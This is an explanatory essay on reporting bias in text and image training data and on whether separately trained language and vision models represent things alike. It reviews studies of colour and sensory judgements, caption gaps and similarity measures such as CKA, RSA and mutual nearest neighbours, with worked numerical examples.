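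## What training on text and images leaves out

Much is missing from training data even though nobody removed it. People write down only a little of what they notice and photograph only some of what they see. A model learns about the world only from these partial records.

### What people don't bother to say

*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) describes *reporting bias*, a mismatch between how often something occurs in text and how often it occurs in the world. For example, grass is typically green, but web text may under-report this because writers assume that readers know it. News reports also mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), people report the extraordinary and skip the trivial because they share most of their knowledge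 of the world and try to communicate efficiently. The bias also affects colour words, which appear less often with objects that have one typical colour than with objects that come in several, according to *The World of an Octopus* (2021).

Captions have the same gaps. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched LAION-2B, a collection of captioned images from the web, for words that express position, number, absence, or before and after. They read samples to estimate how many of these captions described something visible in the picture. About 0.1% of all captions gave a spatial relation, 0.1% an absence, 0.2% a relation in time and 1.7% a count, while the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of captions. Someone who photographs a cat to the left of a dog will usually write "a cat and a dog", because "left of" would suggest that the position matters.

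The caption writers could have supplied this information. Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs, 2 captions in 100 mentioned an absence and 2 in 100 mentioned a relation in time. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, these numbers rose to 52 and 44. When asked only for longer captions, people wrote more of what they already tended to mention.

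Reporting bias makes a fact rarer in the data but seldom removes all evidence of it. Someone who never writes that grass is green may still complain about the green stains it left on white trousers. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked large text models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had found that small models amplify the bias, but Liu and colleagues concluded that very large ones can overcome some forms of it. Greater size helps only if the evidence appears somewhere in the training text.

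How often something appears in the training data also affects how well a model learns it. Kamath and colleagues further trained two versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that takes pictures and text, on about 26,000 examples each. Counting examples made up 6.9% of the data for the first version and 39% for the second. The first then scored 50.7% on a counting test and the second 54.4%. The gain was modest, but it came from changing the mix of examples without adding more.

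Photographs are selective too. A photographer chooses what to photograph and from what angle, and a still image leaves out movement, sound, smell and weight. If training on photographs changes a model's concepts, the change should therefore be largest for concepts of how things look.

### Colours and tones from text alone

A text-only model never receives colours as input, but it is trained on a great deal of text by people who see them. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested how much such models learn about which colours look alike. They took 18 common English colour words and located each in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. Then they extracted the vectors for the same words from three early language models, including BERT.

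For every pair of words, the researchers compared the similarity of the two vectors with the similarity of the two colours. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 0 for unrelated orderings and 1 for identical ones) reached 0.26 in BERT's best layer. This was weak but statistically significant, and it disappeared when they shuffled the colours. The two spaces matched in their broad groups but not in fine order. In both, for instance, violet's neighbours included purple, lavender and pink, while olive and black were far away.

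A learned linear map from the vectors to positions in the colour space did much better. It explained about 0.75 more of the variance than with shuffled colours. The same method scored 0.70 to 0.72 on simple counts of which words occur near each colour word. These counts therefore already contain much of the arrangement.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues described pairs of stimuli in writing, such as two colours by their web colour codes, and asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how similar the two were. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. The researchers averaged ten answers per pair and compared the averages with human data.

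| Stimuli | Model closest to people | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch (25 tones) | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness (8 tones) | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour (14 colours) | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants (16 recordings) | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste (10 flavours) | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre (12 instruments) | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human group agreed with each other at only 0.63. The models also reproduced an octave effect found in human hearing. Tones generally seem less alike the further apart they are in pitch, but two tones an octave apart seem more alike than their distance would suggest.

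The models received pitches and colours as numbers, so they may have calculated their answers. Marjieh and colleagues could largely rule this out for colour. When they replaced the codes with colour names, GPT-4's correlation with people's judgements was still 0.79. With images of the colours it was 0.77, no better than with the names. For pitch, the researchers shifted every frequency slightly so that it no longer matched a standard musical note, and the correlation rose to 0.95. This shows that GPT-4 did not depend on a memorised table of notes, but it could still have worked out the ratio of two frequencies and applied the textbook fact that a ratio of two to one is an octave. Its explanation mentioned the octave in 10 of the 13 comparisons with that ratio. Timbre has no comparable number, and the models did worst on it.

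GPT-4's colour naming also depended on the language of the question. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*sínij*) and light blue (*golubój*), and when Marjieh and colleagues asked in Russian for the names of 330 colours, GPT-4 divided the blues in roughly this way. The colour codes were the same as in the English version, so the boundaries came from how speakers of each language write about colour.

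### Ratings of thousands of words

Similarity between colours is a narrow test. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people rated about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven of the scales, such as how pleasant something is or how easy it is to imagine, don't involve a particular sense or movement. Six measure how strongly people experience the thing through a given sense, and five measure how strongly they experience it through actions of a given part of the body. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on text and images.

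All four models agreed less with people on the sensory and motor scales than on the general ones. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, tested only the two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5's median correlation with people's ratings was 0.64 on the seven general scales and 0.35 on the sensory and motor scales. GPT-4's medians were 0.77 and 0.57. Both models' correlations exceeded 0.90 for pleasantness, but for foot and leg actions they were 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

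People disagree with one another too, so the 2025 study also tested whether a model resembled an individual person less than another person did. The researchers found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of the 28 comparisons on general scales (four models on seven scales), 4 of the 24 on the senses, and 2 of the 20 on movement. All six of these sensory and motor results came from GPT-4. They included taste, which GPT-4 could know about only from what people had written or pictured.

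Models trained on images generally improved most on the properties that photographs can show. Xu and colleagues measured how closely each scale is related to vision in the human ratings. This measure accounted for 70% of the variation across scales in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Ratings of imageability and vision improved a great deal, and ratings of taste and the torso much less. However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the older models was no larger for colour than for pitch, and they attributed the advantage to richer training text. Images probably still contributed, since the pattern appears across 18 scales and models from two companies, but neither study isolates their effect.

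Increasing model size alone may also narrow the gap. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that larger models' ratings mostly follow human patterns, although GPT-4 gave an unusual number of maximum scores for vision.

Further training can narrow this gap without adding a new sense. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of how people experience words through the senses and the body. They then compared how similar 1,572 English words were to one another in the model's ratings and in people's. Training raised the correlation between the two patterns from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings alone raised it to 0.577, even though the Dutch data covered only the senses and the test also covered movement.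 Memorised scores for English words cannot explain the gain from Dutch ratings, so the training probably drew on something the model had already learned from text. But the format of the training data mattered, because training on questions and answers about the senses, without ratings, did little to improve the model's ratings.

### What comes to mind unprompted

A rating scale specifies which aspect of a word the model should consider. Without this guidance, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for the properties, situations or associations that came to mind, as psychologists had earlier asked people. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Another model then sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and inner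 states, social matters, and verbal associations.

Compared with people, the models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions and inner states. They also distributed the categories differently across the words. Their correlation with human answers never exceeded 0.38, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.26, and larger models did not reliably do better. The human data came from a study with German words and the models worked in English, which could account for some of the difference. But a second experiment with other words and categories produced almost the same result, with correlations of 0.37 for the models and 0.92 for people.

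When Chlapanis and colleagues had the same models rate nouns on 14 given scales, the best model reached 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.87 for people. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78% of the human level when rating but only 32% when listing freely. So they can make most of these distinctions when asked, but they don't bring them up on their own as people do.

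Part of this gap may come from the style in which developers train chatbots to answer. Models without that extra training were moderately closer to people, though with the same general profile. Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside two small Gemma 3 models, whose explicit ratings were weakest for the senses. Some internal features followed the human sensory ratings more closely than the models' own answers did. A poor answer therefore does not prove that the information is missing. The same is true of letter counts, which early layers encode and later layers suppress.

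### Telling a text model to "see"

If a model holds sensory knowledge that it does not normally use, a suitable prompt might bring it out. Wang, Isola and Cheung tested this in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) on Qwen3 models, which they describe as trained only on text. They gave the largest model 1,024 picture captions from Wikipedia, with an instruction to imagine seeing what each caption described, an instruction to imagine hearing it, or neither instruction. The model wrote 128 tokens for each caption, and the researchers averaged its internal activity over those tokens to get one vector.

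They compared these vectors with those that DINOv2, a model trained only on images, produced for the matching pictures. They used the mutual nearest-neighbour score, the average share of an item's closest items that two models have in common. The instruction to see raised the score with the image model and lowered it with an audio model. In a parallel test with captions of sounds, the instruction to hear did the opposite.

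One caption described *nasi goreng pattaya*, fried rice in an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the nearest captions included ones about a Korean–Chinese cultural centre and a species of skink. When cued to see, it described the rice, the omelette and the toppings, and the nearest captions were about other plates of food.

The shift depended on the descriptions the model wrote. When Wang and colleagues took the vector from the caption alone, before the model had generated anything, the cue lowered the scores. Replacing the sensory words in the generated text with neutral ones also lowered them. Adding random visual words to the captions did too, so the descriptions had to suit the subject. The descriptions could also be wrong. When told to see a "MOLA map of Suess", a map of a feature on Mars, the model speculated about Dr. Seuss.

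This is good evidence that a text-only model can work out what many things look like and arrange them accordingly, but not that it sees, in the sense of receiving new information about a particular scene. If two photographs of omelettes have the same caption, the model gets the same input for both, so it can't work out which omelette is burnt, whatever instruction it is given. The practical benefit was also small. A text-only model that answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from their captions improved from 64.78% to 67.14% when it had to imagine seeing the pictures first.

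### Pictures as tokens

A *multimodal* model takes more than one kind of input, so it can receive a picture of the omelette. It usually starts by cutting the picture into a grid of small squares, or patches. A picture 224 pixels wide and high contains 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in total, if each patch is 14 pixels wide and high. Each patch consists of 588 numbers, because each of its 196 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value. The model multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector and adds information about the patch's position in the grid. Attention heads then combine information across patches. In a typical chatbot, another learned step converts the results into vectors the same size as text token embeddings, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the user's words.

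Cutting an image into patches need not lose much detail. The version of DINOv2 in Wang and colleagues' experiment uses patches of this size and vectors of 768 numbers, so one vector has room for everything in a patch. Detail can be lost earlier, when the system shrinks a large photograph to fit the grid, or later, when the layers keep only what training has rewarded. For most multimodal models, that training relies heavily on captions.

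Kamath and colleagues tested whether models are weak at things that captions leave out. The models had to choose the right caption for a picture or, for counting, give the right number. People got everything right on these tests. The position test showed two household objects, with one on, under, or to the left or right of the other. The absence test offered four captions of the form "a photo of a [thing] that is not [attribute]", only one of which was true.

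| Model | Position | Absence | Count | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 30.6% | 11.5% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 27.7% | 12.7% | 48.1% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7% | 28.4% | 48.9% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 22.2% | 90.9% | 95.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4% | 42.0% | 92.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT o1 | 97.6% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 97.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 11.1% | 50.0% |

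CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions, did worse than chance on absence because it tends to ignore the word "not". Given a picture of a red car, it scores "not red" higher than "not blue". Relative to chance, it did best at counting, which is also the most common of the four in LAION. Comparing the two CLIP models in the table suggests that coarse patches are not the main cause. The model with patches half as wide has four times as many of them, but it was only a little better at counting and no better at position. Across 32 models of this type, more data and parameters did not improve results on position or on before and after.

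Another possible explanation is that CLIP's training task is too easy, since a model can usually pick the right caption for a picture of a cat and a dog without knowing which animal is on the left. This is compatible with reporting bias, because if captions regularly gave positions, a model would sometimes have to use them to find the match.

The commercial models in this test date from 2024, so their scores do not show what leading models can see now. Most of them already handled position almost perfectly, but they were clearly weak at absence. Their developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether scale or purposely collected examples made the difference. More recent evidence concerns concepts more than vision. Chlapanis and colleagues found that multimodality did not close the gap in free listing.

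### Does text carry the world or only talk about it?

Christopher Manning, a language researcher, has argued that a person who has never seen, touched or heard a *shehnai* still learns something about it when told it is like a traditional Indian oboe. On this view, meaning consists largely of connections between words, which a language model learns. Durt answers in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* that the person understands the comparison only because oboes, music and India already mean something to them. A model has only "co-text", the surrounding words, and not the situations in which people use them. Vallego (2026) makes the same objection in von Uexküll's terms in *AI world models, ecolinguistics, and ecosophical prediction*, arguing that language models perceive human discourse about the world, including its blind spots, rather than the world itself.

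The colour and pitch results favour Manning. They show that text preserves many relations between sensations well enough for a model without eyes or ears to predict how people compare them. Durt can accept this, because he holds that patterns of human language use can make up for much missing context. *Language writ large* also maintains that models lack any connection between words and things, and suggests that constraints in language itself explain much of their success. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues' study, point out that if language already contains rich sensory information, knowledge from words becomes harder to distinguish from knowledge from the senses.

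In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) proposes a way to make the dispute testable. If nobody can measure a difference between the concepts of a text-only system and those of a system with senses, there is little reason to say that the senses matter. Xu and colleagues did measure a difference, which was largest for movement, and this supports Durt and Vallego's view. However, Wu and colleagues removed much of a similar difference by adding only more words and numbers to the data.

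Both sides can cite that last result. It shows that a model can acquire human-like judgments about bodily experience without a body. But the new data were people's reports of their own experience, which ordinary text contains only in part, so the model again learned what people said when asked. Here, as in the caption experiment, the missing information was something people could easily put into words but normally don't.

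This remedy does not cover what people cannot report. Plants under attack from pests release chemical signals that insects can detect and people mostly cannot. Vallego suggests giving AI systems chemical sensors, which could reveal an infestation days before it becomes visible. Such a system could make distinctions that no person makes unaided, but Vallego stresses that people would still choose which sensors to build, where to put them and which signals to treat as noise.

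## Do separately trained models represent things alike?

Developers can train one model on text alone and another on pictures alone. If both models arrange dogs, cars and trees the same way, the arrangement probably comes from something both kinds of data share, such as the world they describe. If the arrangements differ, a text model's concepts may differ from those of a system that sees, even where both give correct answers. Several groups have measured this since 2024 but disagree about what the measurements mean.

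### Comparing vectors with different axes

Two models' vectors can't be meaningfully compared number by number. In one version of DINOv2, the image model from the previous section, a vector has 768 numbers, while in the open language model OpenLLaMA-3B it has 3,200. Even when the lengths match, the fifth number in one model doesn't correspond to the fifth number in the other. Rotating all of a model's vectors together changes every number but keeps the distances between the vectors the same, so researchers compare the distances within one model with those within the other. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky describes this as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

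To compare a language model with an image model, researchers again use captioned pictures, and each picture with its caption counts as one item.

The *mutual nearest-neighbour score*, which Wang and colleagues used in their caption experiment, depends only on which items are closest to which. For each item $i$, let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ other items closest to it in model A, and $N_k^B(i)$ the $k$ closest in model B. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

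$$m_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

It ignores the order of the neighbours and everything further away. Two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) uses every pair of items. It ranks all the pairs by distance $d$ in each model and calculates the rank correlation between the two lists:

$$\text{RSA} = \rho\big(\{d_A(i,j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d_B(i,j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

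*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) also uses every pair, but it takes account of how large the similarities are instead of only ranking them. One first subtracts each model's average vector from all its vectors. The similarity of two items is then their inner product, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. If $\bar K_{ij}$ is the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ in model A and $\bar L_{ij}$ their similarity in model B, then

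$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

An invented example with six items shows how much the measures can differ. To keep the arithmetic short, each vector has two numbers and the example uses straight-line distance. The studies mostly use the angle between vectors.

| Item | Image model | Text model |
|---|---|---|
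| wolf | (−5, −2) | (3, 5) |
| dog | (−5, −1) | (−2, 5) |
| cat | (−5, 3) | (−1, 5) |
| car | (5, 3) | (1, −5) |
| van | (5, −1) | (2, −5) |
| bus | (5, −2) | (−3, −5) |

Both models separate animals from vehicles, the image model with its first number and the text model with its second, but they arrange the members of each group differently. The image model puts the dog next to the wolf, which looks like it, and the van next to the bus. The text model puts the dog next to the cat, perhaps because people write about both as pets, and the van next to the car.

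With $k=2$, every item's two nearest neighbours in both models are the other members of its group, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score is 1. With $k=1$, only the cat and the car have the same nearest neighbour in both models (the dog and the van, respectively), so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. Choosing neighbours at random would give 0.2 on average.

For CKA, the similarity of wolf and dog is $(-5)(-5)+(-2)(-1)=27$ in the image model and $(3)(-2)+(5)(5)=19$ in the text model. Over all 36 combinations, the products of the two models' similarities add up to 22,500, and each model's squared similarities add up to 23,284. CKA is therefore 22,500/23,284, or 0.97. It is this high because the large gap between animals and vehicles dominates the sums.

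RSA is only 0.64. The animal–vehicle distances are all nearly equal, from 10 to 11.7, but RSA still ranks them and gives their order as much weight as any other. The wolf and the bus are one of the closest animal–vehicle pairs in the image model but the furthest apart in the text model. So two models can look almost identical or quite different, depending on the measure.

### The 2024 experiment

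*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models trained on different data and modalities converge on one shared representation of reality as they become more capable. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Here, pictures and texts are shadows of the same world. The paper gives theoretical reasons to expect convergence, but most of the later dispute is about its measurements.

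Huh and colleagues compared three families of language models with five kinds of vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They averaged a language model's activations over the tokens of each caption to get one vector per caption. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest mutual nearest-neighbour score, with $k=10$.

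The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models agreed most with CLIP, which learns from captions, and this agreement fell after CLIP was trained further on image classification alone. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did.

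The scores were low. DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B score 0.135 in this set-up, which means that, on average, 1.35 of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours, so the agreement is roughly 14 times chance, but more than eight of the ten neighbours still differ on average. The best pairs reached 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether such scores reflect strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

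They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They preferred nearest neighbours because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is reasonable, but it makes the result depend entirely on how close the ten nearest neighbours really are.

The paper also notes that two models cannot converge on the same representation if their inputs carry different information. For example, words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues varied the level of detail in a set of captions and found that more detailed captions raised the agreement. They suggested that the information two inputs share limits how closely the models can agree, but did not settle whether this limit matters in practice.

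### Scores that rise with model size

Maria Brbić, who leads a research group at EPFL, wondered why a measure would show any similarity between two random models that have never seen data. Her question led to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), according to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026). The paper identifies two ways a model's size can raise its similarity score without any real agreement between models.

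The first is width, the length of the vectors. In a finite sample, even random vectors match slightly by accident, and these small matches add up. For CKA, the score that two independent models get by chance grows roughly as $d/n$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $n$ is the number of items. In the 2024 set-up this ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8, so chance raised the scores of wide models considerably. The mutual nearest-neighbour score nearly avoids this problem because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, does not depend on width.

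If researchers report only the most similar pair of layers, the number of layers affects the result on any similarity measure. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each offer 1,600. The highest of 1,600 random numbers tends to be larger than the highest of 144, so deeper models can look more similar by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test. They shuffle the captions so that each picture gets the caption of a random other item, which destroys any real relationship but leaves the width and depth of the models unchanged. They then repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including the search for the best pair of layers, and do this 200 times. With the real score, that makes 201 scores. The 191st from the bottom becomes the threshold $\tau$, so at most ten of the 201 lie above it. The corrected score is

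$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

If the threshold were 0.5, a raw score of 0.4 would become 0, a score of 0.6 would become 0.2, and a score of 1, meaning perfect agreement, would stay at 1.

They applied the test to 204 pairs of language and vision models from the 2024 study. The correction reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The trend also disappeared for other measures that use all the distances, but the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with sufficiently large video models.

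A further test used a version of CKA that gives weight only to items very close together, and it found no agreement after correction. The models therefore place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues proposed that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation, because two models with the same distances must also have the same neighbours, but the reverse does not hold.

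The correction weakens the 2024 experiment less than it weakens the wider claim of a single shared representation, because Huh and colleagues had originally relied on nearest neighbours. Gröger's group discussed the findings with Huh's group before publication, and Brbić told EPFL that the response was "very constructive".

### More items to choose from

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions whether shared nearest neighbours are good evidence that two models represent things alike. A collection of 1,024 assorted pictures may contain only a few vehicles. Any model that can recognise a vehicle will then have those few as the neighbours of a car, because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, the image model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Both are better neighbours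 than those in the smaller collection, but they no longer match each other.

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items and used DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B to find each one's neighbours in increasingly large collections, with up to a million items from Wikipedia and 15 million from the web.

| Items to choose from | Score with $k=10$ | Score with $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
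| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With 15 million items, the models share an average of 0.08 of their ten nearest neighbours instead of 1.35. Most of the remaining matches in the large collections were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. The overlap, a fraction of 0.008, is still thousands of times the chance level, which is below one in a million. Koepke and colleagues reply that beating chance is not the issue, because two models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail.

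The fall matters because models of the same modality keep a fairly steady score as the collection grows. With $k=1$ and collections of up to a million items, the score between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62, and the score between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Over the same range, the score between text and images fell about fiftyfold. The fall remained when the researchers repeated the test with other vision and language models, and with a new search for the best layers at each size. It also appeared between text and video and between text and audio, in collections of up to 100,000 items.

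If the number of neighbours $k$ instead grows with the collection, staying at one hundredth of the items (about 10 of 1,024, or 10,000 of a million), the score between text and images stays roughly constant. This matches the difference between $k=2$ and $k=1$ in the six-item example. Two models that both group vehicles together will share many of their 10,000 nearest neighbours, even if they never agree on the nearest one. The link with capability also depends on $k$. In the collection of a million, stronger language models agreed noticeably more with DINOv2 when $k$ was 10,000, but not when it was 10.

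The strict test may be too strict for short captions, since many different pictures fit the words "a red car". Koepke and colleagues tested this by giving captions several pictures each, and pictures several captions each. The standard scores fell in both cases, even with $k$ at one hundredth of the items. They consider this a flaw in the measure, which does not distinguish disagreement from a difference in how many items each modality has. But short captions do not explain the whole fall in the large collections. When they replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words, written by a Gemini model, scores were higher throughout but still dropped as the collection grew.

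### Do stronger language models still agree more?

Huh and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that agreement will keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this in the original set-up of 1,024 items with 55 language models, many of them released since the 2024 study. They fitted a line to the models from that study and checked whether it predicted the scores of the models that now outperform those.

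On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the old trend did not hold for the newer models. The trend line predicted their agreement with DINOv2 worse than their average would have, and agreement seemed to level off. Leaving out models trained further after the basic text-prediction stage made no difference. On two measures closer to text prediction, the old trend partly continued, with an $R^2$ of 0.30 on one and 0.49 on the other. Most of these comparisons held the vision model fixed, which could itself limit agreement, although the levelling-off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2.

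The Wikipedia captions may be part of the reason. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models with DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, on several sets of captioned pictures. They then tested whether the language models that agreed more with DINOv3 also scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU score |
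|---|---|
| Short, machine-written (CC3M) | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Short and noisy, from Wikipedia (WIT) | 0.46 |
| Long and detailed, written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| The same DOCCI captions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

So the trend holds if the captions describe the pictures well, even if they are short. It does not hold for every ability. With the detailed captions, higher agreement was also associated with better answers to science questions, but not significantly with better results in school mathematics, which may depend less on knowing what things are like.

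Good captions raised the scores as well. On two sets of human-written captions, the best pairs of text and image models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same modality. These pairs even scored higher than CLIP's own text and image parts, which its developers trained to match. But Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so by Koepke and colleagues' argument these scores still concern broad groups. The two studies are compatible, because stronger language models may be getting better at sorting things into the groups that a vision model uses without matching it on which items within a group are most alike.

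*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text model with only 109 million parameters matched vision models' representations more closely than language models 660 times its size did. The model's developers conclude that next-token prediction is a very inefficient way to achieve this similarity.

### How far longer captions help

If text and image models represent things differently only because captions leave out details, sufficiently long captions should remove the difference. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. They used a Gemini model to write captions of various lengths, up to 500 words, and corrected the scores with Gröger's permutation test. As a ceiling, they took the similarity between two vision models' representations of the same pictures. Measured by RSA, that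 similarity was about 0.95 for two models of one family and 0.82 for DINOv2 and DINOv3.

Agreement between text and images rose with caption length at first, then leveled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words. By then, it had reached 83–92% of the vision ceiling in CKA but only 51–58% in RSA. The representations of language models given the same captions agreed closely at every length, so the captions contained detail that these models represent consistently but arrange differently from the vision models.

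The contrast between CKA and RSA has the same cause as in the six-item example. Koepke and colleagues confirmed this by reducing the vectors of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B to the few directions in which they vary most. With three directions, RSA between the two models was 0.75. As they restored the other directions, RSA fell to 0.55, while CKA hardly changed. The first three directions account for 80% of what CKA measures, although they contain less than a third of the variation in either model. Restoring the others brought each model's ranking of distances closer to the ranking from its full vectors, so the variation they added was not noise. RSA between two vision models or two language models barely fell when these directions were restored.

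When Koepke and colleagues calculated RSA separately inside each class, the agreement between text and images was 77–85% of the vision ceiling, much better than for all pictures together. With 1,000 equally large classes, about 999 in every 1,000 pairs of pictures join two different classes. The overall figure therefore depends mostly on comparisons such as whether this wolf is nearer to this bus than that cat is to that van, and small details of the individual pictures decide these. Averaging the pictures in each class removes those details, and it raised RSA to 0.79. The least similar pair of vision models reached 0.94, so the agreement between text and images about classes is still incomplete. The details of individual pictures cause much of the overall disagreement, but two models can still agree fairly well about which of several dogs look alike.

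### Is "local" agreement really local?

Gröger and colleagues found that agreement about neighbourhoods remains after their correction. Koepke and colleagues accept the correction but dispute the word "local". Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are about 1% of the collection, and at that proportion scores stay constant as the collection grows. On their reading, the test measured whether two models put an item in the same broad category. When they looked at much smaller neighbourhoods, the agreement collapsed.

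They also doubt that global agreement disappears. Gröger and colleagues used the original Wikipedia captions, which are short and often say little about the picture. With new captions for the same 1,024 pictures, the corrected CKA between text and images rose from 0.66 to 0.82 as the captions grew longer, and the corrected RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64. This result and Gröger and colleagues' main finding can both be true, because the new figures concern the amount of agreement, while the main finding was that agreement on global measures does not grow with model size. The argument about neighbourhoods seems stronger than the Aristotelian hypothesis in its general form, because Gröger and colleagues never tested a collection large enough to contain very close neighbours.

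Neither Gröger's group nor Phillip Isola's, which proposed the Platonic hypothesis in 2024, appears to have published a reply. Koepke and colleagues thank Isola, the 2024 paper's senior author, for discussing their disagreements openly. Before their paper appeared, Isola argued in Quanta Magazine that science looks for universals, and that the ways in which models differ explain less than what they have in common. Alexei Efros, who co-wrote Koepke's paper and once advised three of the 2024 paper's four authors, thinks the differences reveal more. He pointed out that people go to art museums instead of only reading the catalogue. The disagreement is partly about which question is more interesting. The differences matter more for ontology mismatch, since a shared category of "vehicle" is little help to someone whose instruction depends on a finer distinction.

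### Different arrangements and missing concepts

Koepke and colleagues describe text and image models as having distinct but overlapping Umwelten. Ay and Löhr use "Umwelt" to mean the distinctions a system can make, and none of these measures tests those distinctions directly. In the six-item example, both models can tell all six items apart, although they share only a third of their nearest neighbours.

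The models differ in how easily a given concept can be read from their vectors. In the image model, a single cut-off on the second number separates the dog and the wolf from the cat. In the text model, the cat lies between the dog and the wolf, so picking out the canines among the animals takes two cut-offs. The concept can be read from both models, but the text model has no simple representation of it, just as the "matching" agent's ontology had no simple representation of the coin.

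A low score therefore does not show that a concept in one model has no counterpart in the other. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single linear map from a vision model's vectors to a language model's input let the combined system caption pictures and answer questions about them well. Models with a high score can still differ. With $k=2$ the six-item models have a perfect score, yet the animal most like a dog is a wolf in one and a cat in the other.

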